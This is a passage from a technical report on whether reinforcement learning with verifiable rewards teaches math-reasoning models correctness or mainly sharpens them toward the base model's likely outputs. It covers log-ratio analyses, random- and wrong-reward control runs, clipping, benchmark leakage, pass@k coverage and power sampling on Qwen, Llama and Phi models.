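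|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 41.0% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 44.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval (coding) | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval (coding) | 32.6% | 37.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval (coding) | 54.9% | 56.1% |

These gains reflect a relation within prompts, since the choice is between responses to the same problem. The relation is strong for the Qwen models on mathematics and much weaker elsewhere in the table.

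Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared likelihood with correctness for models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. Across the problems in a benchmark, likelier responses were usually correct more often. The main exception was IFEval, a test of following instructions, where base models showed a negative correlation. To compare responses to the same prompt, they drew 32 for each prompt and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. These correlations were spread roughly symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Consistent with this, majority voting over final answers usually did better when each response counted equally than when likelier ones counted more.

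This contrast can arise if a model's confidence is higher on easy problems than on hard ones but does not differ between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

The near-zero correlations are only partly reassuring for the log-ratio. Zenn and Geiping sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which removes most unlikely responses. Tomihari and Sato sampled at a temperature of 1, so much of their gain from choosing likely responses may have come from discarding rambling or broken ones. The correlation is therefore probably stronger in the temperature-1 samples of a log-ratio study. Sharpening also seems unusually easy to confuse with reward on MATH500, one of the most popular benchmarks.

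Zenn and Geiping also found that the correlation within a prompt tends to rise with the share of correct responses, although the results varied widely. If this holds for the model under study, a regression on ℓ alone will overstate the exponent on easy prompts and may understate it on hard ones, even if the true exponent is the same for all prompts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in training, where rewards based on a model's own confidence help when that confidence agrees with correctness and fail badly otherwise.

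### What else separates correct from wrong responses

A gap in log-ratio between correct and wrong responses of equal base likelihood shows that training favoured something more common in the correct ones, though not necessarily correctness itself.

Format is the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference in log-ratio between correct and wrong responses. Tomihari and Sato print a base-model response to a parallelogram problem that reaches the correct answer, 17, by a valid vector calculation. The response does not put the number in the required box, so the checker marks it wrong. If RL raises the probability of boxed answers, the log-ratio of this response will fall relative to that of a boxed 17. An analyst using the checker's labels would attribute the difference to a reward for correct mathematics.

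Labeling each response in two ways can resolve this. One label records the training checker's verdict, and the other records whether the final value is right, regardless of format. At equal ℓ, comparing correct values with and without a box measures the effect of format, and comparing right and wrong boxed values measures the effect of correctness. The checker's verdict is still the better label for reconstructing the reward used in training, including its mistakes.

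Suppose that training rewarded format separately and with the same weight as correctness. If 95% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones follow the format at a given ℓ, the measured gap is 1.35/β instead of 1/β. The same calculation applies to any other feature that training affected, such as length or style. Length is relevant here because two responses with equal total likelihood can have very different lengths. In the parallelogram example, a response from power sampling contains Python code and made-up output for it, and the checker accepts its answer. If RL favoured responses with code, and code were more common among correct responses, the preference for code would appear as part of the task reward.

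One can measure such features and add them to the regression. If the coefficient on correctness hardly changes, the features probably don't explain it. If it drops sharply, they may explain the gap. However, adjusting for length, like length matching, can remove part of what the model learned from the task reward.

Labelling errors make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If 5% of the responses labelled correct are wrong, and 10% of those labelled wrong are correct, the measured gap is about 85% of the true gap.

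### Why two checkpoints cannot settle the question

Even perfect labels and unlimited samples leave one ambiguity. Training with the task reward r and sharpening exponent α has the same optimum as training without sharpening on the reward

r + β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y|x).

The equivalence goes deeper than the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + the average of log π_ref under π,

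where H is entropy. Replacing π_ref with the power distribution multiplies the last term by α and subtracts the constant log Z_α. A penalty toward the power distribution is therefore the same as a penalty toward π_ref plus a reward of β(α − 1)·log π_ref, apart from a constant. The two objectives have the same gradient for every policy, so with exact gradients even the intermediate checkpoints would be identical.

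In the four-response example, β is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The equivalent rewards for A, B, C and D are 0, −1.32, −2.32 and −3.32. A developer who wanted answers that were both correct and typical of the base model could have chosen these rewards deliberately. The final probabilities would match those in the table exactly, and reward would account for the whole log-ratio.

There is also a continuum of descriptions between these two, because any fraction of the ℓ term can be moved from the sharpening into the reward. The two-line method picks one by assuming that the task reward depends only on correctness. This assumption is reasonable for RLVR, but it comes from knowing how people train such models, not from the two checkpoints.

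This problem is an instance of a general one in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy does not uniquely determine a reward and a planning algorithm, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. Sharpening is like an unknown quirk in the planning algorithm, and testing more prompts will not reveal whether it belongs to that algorithm or to the reward.

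The reward is much less ambiguous when the planning algorithm is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers agents that choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, at a known inverse temperature. Their policy determines the reward up to two kinds of transformation. Potential shaping adds the change in some function of the state to the reward at each step. Over a complete response, these additions sum to a constant for the prompt if the function is zero at the end. S′-redistribution moves reward between possible next states without changing its average, so it has no effect when a token fully determines the next state, as in ordinary text generation. In this report's notation, only the prompt constant remains unknown once α and β are known.

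The 2022 paper and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also analyse fully optimal agents that use every optimal action. Their behaviour is consistent with many more rewards, since it shows which actions are best but not by how much. This case would apply to training without a KL penalty if it ever reached its optimum.

### What training records and control runs add

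Training records can supply the missing assumption. If the code shows that the reward contained only correctness and format, a slope in ℓ must come from the optimiser, the sampling or another part of the objective rather than the intended reward. Useful records include the reward function, the KL coefficient, any resets of the reference model, length penalties, and entropy bonuses.

An entropy bonus shows how much such a record can matter. Suppose the developer adds η·H(π) to the usual objective, where H is the entropy over whole responses. Using the identity above, the optimum becomes

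π_RL(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(x,y)/(β+η)).

When η equals β, the exponent is 0.5 and the reward gap is half as large as without the bonus. Someone who knew about the bonus would expect this flattening and would take an exponent of 1 as a sign that something else had sharpened the model. In practice, the bonus usually applies to individual tokens, so this formula is only approximate.

The recorded KL coefficient is less useful for predicting the size of the reward gap. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with α = 1 and β = 0.01, for which the formula gives a gap of 100 nats. Accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 58.3% to 64.0%, although the original model solved 87.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The formula does not strictly apply to test problems like these, but training clearly achieved a gap far below 100 nats. The gap from a two-line fit is therefore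 best interpreted as the effect training achieved, not as an estimate of 1/β in the configuration file.

Measuring how much of the slope the optimiser caused requires a control model trained with the same recipe but without the task reward, since records alone are not enough.

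## Training control models without the task reward

A control model starts from the same reference as the RL model and trains on the same prompts with the same optimiser, but its reward carries no information about which answers are correct. If a change also appears in the control, the task reward is not needed to explain it.

The replacement reward determines what the control measures. Random rewards give the model nothing to learn, so any consistent change comes from the optimiser. Rewarding each response by its log-likelihood under the base model trains the model to sharpen, so the result shows how much sharpening can raise accuracy. Nearly all the published experiments compare accuracy rather than log-ratios, so they are only indirect evidence about how to divide a log-ratio between sharpening and task reward.

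### Four objectives in one training procedure

Mittal and colleagues trained models on four objectives with the same procedure, changing only the reward and the KL penalty.

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 if correct | none | any distribution over correct responses |
| Tilted sampling | 1 if correct | toward the power distribution, with weight β | power distribution tilted toward correct responses |
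| Likelihood maximisation | base log-likelihood | none | the single most likely response |
| Tempered sampling | none | toward the power distribution, with weight 1 | the power distribution |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on the MATH training problems for 500 steps, with 32 problems per step and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained for 1,000 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with 64 problems per step and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Every run sampled eight responses per problem and subtracted the average reward of the other seven from each response's reward, a method known as leave-one-out (RLOO). All three models had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have sharpened them.

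| Model and benchmark | Before training | Task reward, end of run | Likelihood, stopped early | Likelihood, end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3% | 66.9% | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2% | 51.5% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6% | 32.2% | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4% | 16.6% | 13.6% | 4.9% |

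On MATH500, likelihood training reproduced about 60% of the task reward's gain for Qwen2.5 if stopped early, but only 20% for Llama. On the competition problems (AIME and HMMT), training on the task reward scored 12 to 29 points higher than likelihood training by the end of the runs. When both runs were stopped early, the gap was 8 points on AIME 2024, 3 on HMMT and half a point on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

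Tempered sampling with a mild exponent is a stronger control. With α = 1.25 and no task reward, Qwen3-4B trained without collapsing and finished at 35.2% on AIME 2024, 28.3% on AIME 2025 and 15.3% on HMMT. Its gains were half as large as those from the task reward on AIME 2024, about 15% as large on AIME 2025 and about 80% as large on HMMT. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 also rose from 45.6% to 62.2%, compared with 66.7% with the task reward. A rise in pass@k therefore doesn't rule out sharpening. Sharpening may raise pass@k by shortening responses, so that fewer hit the generation limit before reaching an answer.

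### Short answers and the likelihood optimum

The likelihood-trained models collapsed because they were approaching the optimum of their training reward, which is a bad policy, and not because they were poorly optimised. In Qwen3-4B, the training reward kept improving while validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the responses grew shorter.

This happens because total log-likelihood is biased toward short responses. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending its response immediately, a log-likelihood of −9.2. A correct 300-token solution that averages −0.3 nats per token has a log-likelihood of −90, so the empty response is about e^81 times as likely as that solution. Ordinary sampling almost never produces the empty response, because the many possible longer responses together hold nearly all the probability. Likelihood maximisation selects it because it compares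 responses individually.

To test this explanation, Mittal and colleagues made every training response run to the full length and counted the likelihood of all its tokens, including any after the end marker. In evaluation, responses still stopped at the first end marker. This change removed most of the collapse, and likelihood training finished at 60.0% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5 and 44.5% for Llama. Qwen2.5 still lost some variety, as its pass@16 fell from 87.5% to 79.6%, whereas training with the task reward at the same fixed length raised it to 89.4%.

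The tilted runs show how strong a task reward must be to overcome this preference for short text. With α = 4 and β = 0.01, Qwen2.5 finished at 19.4%, no better than with no task reward. With β = 0.0001, it finished at 65.6%. At the tilted optimum with β = 0.01, the reward gives a correct response a 100-nat advantage, but the exponent multiplies any difference in log-likelihood under the reference model by four. A wrong response is therefore still more probable than a correct one if its log-likelihood under the reference model is more than 25 nats higher. With β = 0.0001, it would have to be more than 2,500 nats higher.

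A likelihood-trained control is therefore useful only while its responses have normal lengths. Once it learns to stop immediately, it is little help in interpreting the RL model's log-ratio, because the RL model has probably not changed in that way.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

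| A response earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer | +13.8 |

Only the coin-toss reward carries no information about the response. Rewarding the most common answer often rewards the correct one. Rewarding wrong labels may also help, according to Shao and colleagues, because many are close to the right answer and because the model has to state a readable answer to match one.

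The effect depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from wrong labels, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Smaller models benefited less from random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

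Much of the gain on MATH500 came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

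Random rewards thus produced about three quarters of the accuracy gain, but that does not make three quarters of the correct-reward model's log-ratio unrelated to the task, because the two models changed in different ways. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose sharply and then declined as it got better at reasoning in words. On a response without code, the two models' log-ratios could have opposite signs.

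### The dispute over clipping

Random rewards have a consistent effect, which is surprising because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Every response therefore has an expected advantage of zero under coin-toss rewards, so increases and decreases in probability should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping upsets this balance. In slides on *Spurious Rewards*, they give the example of a token with probability 0.85 and a clip setting of 0.2. The upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restrains an increase. The lower limit is 0.68, so clipping can restrain a decrease, and the token's probability tends to rise. A token with probability 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and training can reach both. When they removed clipping, accuracy varied across random seeds and improved little or not at all on average. In Interconnects'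 *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author adds that this drift helps only when the model already favours good behaviour, which would explain why most other models don't benefit.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect of random rewards to the algorithm. On MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLOO, which follows the true policy gradient, and REBEL, which follows the natural gradient, left accuracy flat under random rewards. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another. In a simulated choice between two equally good actions, GRPO favoured whichever was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. Mittal and colleagues used RLOO, so their sharpening probably came from the objectives they chose and not from the kind of drift seen with GRPO.

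In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the settings of Shao and colleagues and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed far less than the unclipped updates. They also found gains in a distilled Llama model and in QwQ-32B, so the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math.

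Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to accurate models. If n of G responses are correct, a real checker would give the correct ones a total reward of n(G − n)/G above the group average. This total is the useful signal, and a random reward loses all of it on average, however accurate the model is. The argument can explain why training is steadier when most responses are correct, since the random variation is then smaller, but not why accuracy should rise on average.

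The two sides agree more about entropy than about accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall with clipping and rise without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to the upper clipping limit and reports lower entropy under random rewards across a broad set of model families. A random-reward control therefore needs to use the same clipping as the real run, or it will measure the drift of a different optimiser.

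### Leaked problems and the starting checkpoint

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains on MATH500 come from test problems in Qwen's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both rates were zero on a benchmark released later. Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have leaked and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

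*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for memorised answers and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Problems the model had newly learned to solve would also meet this criterion, so this evidence for memorisation is weaker than that from the completion test.

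Formatting accounts for part of the gains too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the accuracy of the starting models. Better prompts and answer extraction would have achieved some of the improvement without training. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain only brought it up to the accuracy it already had without the chat template. If the real run and its control learn the format equally well, comparing them cancels out this part of the gain.

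Leakage cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Shortly afterwards, once the model had begun training on a more selective mixture of data, the average gain was 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs in this second average reached 59.0% to 77.5%, while the others gained little or nothing. The effect was not consistent across later checkpoints either. Over 12 of them, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

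Mao and colleagues also trained the two neighbouring checkpoints on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. On responses written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference came from the starting weights. This agrees with *Mirage or Method?*, which relates such effects to how well the model could already do the task. A control must therefore start from the same checkpoint as the RL stage, since even a neighbouring checkpoint may respond differently.

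The results vary so much between runs that a single control run is almost uninformative. Even with eight runs in the split group, the standard error of the mean is roughly 10 points.

### Changing entropy without changing the reward

Another possible control rewards the model for confidence or low entropy, but such a reward carries information about correctness whenever the model's likelier answers tend to be right. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with two runs that both assign rewards by coin toss. The runs differ only in clipping, which makes entropy fall in one and rise in the other.

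Qwen2.5-Math-7B often became more accurate on MATH500 even as its entropy rose. When Chen and colleagues trained it on past AIME problems instead, accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without meaningful gain. They conclude, in line with the earlier results on sharpening, that lower entropy helps when the model already favours mostly correct responses. This pair of runs would show how much clipping alone changes the slope of the log-ratio against base log-likelihood.

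### Subtracting a control run's log-ratio

No published study appears to have subtracted a control run's log-ratio from that of a task-reward run. Wu and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of models before and after RL. They found that the wording changed less and the KL divergence per token was smaller on MATH500 than on their clean arithmetic problems. Because KL divergence is an average, it cannot show which responses gained probability or whether the same ones gained in both runs.

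The calculation itself is simple. One pools equal numbers of responses from the reference model, the RL model and the control, then scores all of them under all three. The reference model's log-likelihood cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

log π_RL(y|x) − log π_control(y|x).

If the RL model is a tilted optimum and the control is a power distribution with the same α, this difference equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt. The table shows the difference for the earlier example, in which training used α = 2 and doubled the weight of correct responses. It also includes a control that stopped too early, at α = 1.5. The differences are calculated from unrounded values.

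| Response | Correct? | RL log-ratio | Control, α = 2 | Difference | Control, α = 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +0.46 | +0.39 | +0.08 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| B | yes | −0.45 | −0.53 | +0.08 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| C | no | −1.15 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.23 | −0.92 |
| D | no | −1.84 | −1.22 | −0.62 | −0.58 | −1.26 |

With the matched control, the gap between correct and wrong responses is 0.69, which equals the reward. With the control that stopped early, the mean gap is 1.10, because half of the sharpening remains. A control that had sharpened too much would make the gap too small.

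The RL model and the control can sharpen by different amounts even when both runs stop at the same step. Stopping them at the same entropy doesn't fix this, because the task reward also lowers entropy. It is safer to regress the RL model's log-ratio on the control's log-ratio and on correctness, after centring all three within each prompt. In the example with the early control, this gives a coefficient of 2 on the control and recovers the reward of 0.69. The log-ratio of a single control trained on random rewards may be mostly noise, so one should first average the log-ratios of several such controls. Otherwise the noise pulls the coefficient toward zero, and the regression removes too little of the sharpening.

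The runs also follow different paths. With a real checker, ordinary gradient steps raise the probability of correct responses faster when those responses are already likely. This effect disappears with random rewards, because the expected gradient without clipping is zero. In the earlier ordinary-gradient example, A and B were both correct but ended with log-ratios of +0.51 and −0.52. A random-reward control would on average keep both log-ratios close to zero, at least with small steps, so subtracting the control's log-ratios would leave the whole difference of 1.03 in what looks like the task reward.

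Sharpening and the task reward can also interact. As the real run becomes more accurate, more of its groups contain only correct responses and provide no signal. Coin tosses almost never give 16 responses the same reward, so the control keeps updating on prompts where the real run has stopped. Checking the control's responses and then shuffling the resulting rewards within each group can reduce this mismatch. The same number of responses in each group are still rewarded, but the rewards no longer depend on which responses are correct. The match is still imperfect because the two models soon write different responses, so clipping acts on different text.

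Comparing the models token by token can show where these differences arise. *Sparse but Critical* makes this comparison on text written by the RL model. Adding the control would show whether it changes at the same positions and toward the same tokens as the RL model. The comparison should also use text written by the control, because text from the RL model mostly follows the choices that the RL model prefers.

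One can measure the sharpening that a random-reward control misses by keeping the task reward and changing the sharpening instead. The penalty from Lochab and colleagues pulls correct responses toward equal probability, and it left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged. If the slope of the log-ratio against base log-likelihood among correct responses is much smaller with this penalty than without it, the model did not need the extra slope to earn the task reward.

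## Comparing the RL model with a sharpened reference model

A control run shows how a model changes without the task reward, but it takes about as much compute as the RL stage. It takes less compute to sharpen the reference model during generation, without changing its weights, by sampling in a way that favours likely responses. If RL only sharpened the model, a suitably sharpened reference model should solve the same problems equally often and write similar text. Most published comparisons use the number of problems each model solves, and fewer use the probabilities that make up the log-ratio.

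### Coverage over many attempts

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the coverage of base models and their RL-trained versions, drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem. The base models included Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, and the RL training used GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The RL models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and mostly overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those and no others.

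With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful responses to the hardest problems each model solved. For the base model on AIME 2024, five of the six clear cases had at least one response with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses probably explain little of its coverage.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

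| Model | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Coverage fell even on the training problems. Accuracy cannot fall on any problem at the optimum for a correctness reward, so coverage fell because real training departs from that optimum. One likely reason is that rare correct responses often don't appear in a group of eight.

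Base models do not always have wider coverage, though. After 150 training steps, the RL model covered five more of the 500 problems in MATH500 than the base model did, and versions trained with five other algorithms also covered slightly more than the base model.

### Matching the entropy

RL models write less varied text, which could by itself limit how many problems they solve in many attempts. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of an RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B until its output entropy matched that of the base model at a temperature of 0.6. On the AMC23 competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

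This comparison directly tests token-level sharpening. If RL had only raised every next-token distribution to the power 1.5, sampling the RL model at a temperature of 0.9 would exactly reproduce the base model at 0.6, including its coverage and entropy. The remaining gap is therefore evidence against a uniform change of temperature. RL may still have sharpened the distribution over whole responses, because a change in token temperature cannot undo that.

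### What pass@k leaves out

Researchers disagree about whether longer training widens coverage. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL models could eventually surpass their base models with more training. The training method also matters, since the penalty from Lochab and colleagues widened coverage with almost no change in accuracy.

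Wider coverage does not have to come from the task reward, as the tempered-sampling controls showed. Talwar and colleagues likewise trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match power distributions without a checker. An exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, but larger exponents lowered it.

Narrower coverage also fails to distinguish sharpening from training on correctness. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.2%. Average accuracy rises from 21% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 70%. Sharpening would do this if the base model's most likely answer to the harder problem was wrong. Training on correctness could do it too, if correct responses to the harder problem rarely appeared in a group of sampled responses and updates on other problems made them even rarer.

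Pass@k also ignores most of what the log-ratio contains. For a single problem, its expected value is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the model's accuracy on that problem. How the model divides probability among its correct responses, or among its wrong ones, makes no difference. The earlier four-response prompt illustrates this. Squaring the reference probabilities raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, and so does a suitable correctness reward.

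| Response | Correct? | Reference probability | Sharpening, α = 2: probability (log-ratio) | Correctness reward: probability (log-ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.735 (+0.39) | 0.609 (+0.20) |
| B | yes | 0.2 | 0.118 (−0.53) | 0.244 (+0.20) |
| C | no | 0.2 | 0.118 (−0.53) | 0.098 (−0.71) |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.029 (−1.22) | 0.049 (−0.71) |

The two trained models have the same pass@k at every k, but the log-ratio of B is negative in one and positive in the other.

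### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du sharpen the reference model directly, with a sampler that aims at the power distribution. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. In their experiments α is 4, and the sampler builds a response of up to 3,072 tokens in blocks of 192:

1. Extend the text by one block, sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 1/α.
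2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, again at a temperature of 1/α.
3. Keep the new version y′ or return to the old version y, according to the rule below.
4. Repeat the rewriting ten times, then add the next block.

The probability of keeping the new version is the smaller of 1 and

[π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y)]^α · q(y|y′)/q(y′|y),

where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. The first factor favours text that is likely under the reference model. The second corrects for the fact that the proposals already favour such text. With enough steps, the samples follow the power distribution exactly.

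A short calculation shows what this rule rewards in practice. A proposal at a temperature of 1/α has a probability proportional to the reference probability raised to α, so the likelihoods in the two factors cancel. What remains, for rewrites of equal length, is

exp((α − 1) · (H(y) − H(y′))),

where H(y) is the sum of the Rényi entropies of the reference model's next-token distributions over the rewritten positions. The sampler therefore tends to keep a rewrite that passes through fewer uncertain positions.

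On MATH500, the method needs about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares its accuracy with that of models trained by GRPO on the MATH training problems. HumanEval tests coding, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
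| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
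| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH500 and made it worse at coding. Low-temperature sampling alone can produce much of power sampling's gain. It gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 19 of the 25 points that power sampling added on MATH500.

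The near-parity also does not show that the trained model resembles a power distribution, because the sampler probably does not reach that distribution either. Talwar and colleagues ran it for 400 steps and found that at large α it got stuck on whatever likely text it had found. They also found that the final candidates of a sequential Monte Carlo sampler with 64 candidates shared only six distinct beginnings. With Qwen2.5-7B, this kind of sampler scored 70.6% on MATH500, while a crude search that kept the four most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. On this benchmark, then, searching for likely text recovers most of GRPO's accuracy gain, whether or not the text follows a power distribution.

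### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on AIME, where correct solutions are longer and much rarer. Their RL version of Qwen3-4B-Base had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, none of them from AIME 2022 or 2023. It scored 19.3% on the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025, up from 10.0% for the base model. They ran the power sampler on the base model with α = 4, using 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. The next table includes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

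| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling brought no real improvement over greedy decoding in any of the four comparisons. Each test has only 30 problems and the greedy figures come from a single run, so differences of a few points between the sampling methods mean little. The gap to the RL model is more consistent, at 6 to 14 points.

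These results count less against sharpening than they seem to, because the sampler worked poorly on long responses. It left 22.4% of responses without a final answer, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling, and 13.1% ended in repetition, compared with 6.7%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that avoids uncertain positions may tend to produce it. The limit of 8,192 tokens also made each block 512 tokens long, while the number of rewrites stayed at ten. Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more rewrites, so the sampler was probably even further from the power distribution on AIME than on MATH500.

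The two studies also disagree about MATH500, partly because their baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling added only 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. But their baseline used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which already sharpens each next-token distribution with an exponent of 1.67, so it included some of the benefit that Karan and Du credit to sharpening. Since one should compute the log-ratio at temperature 1, it may contain more sharpening than these percentages suggest.

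Power sampling improved Qwen3-4B-Base's reliability on MATH500, but not the number of problems it solved. Over eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. It solved only two problems with power sampling that it did not solve with ordinary sampling.

### Borrowing the RL model's tokens

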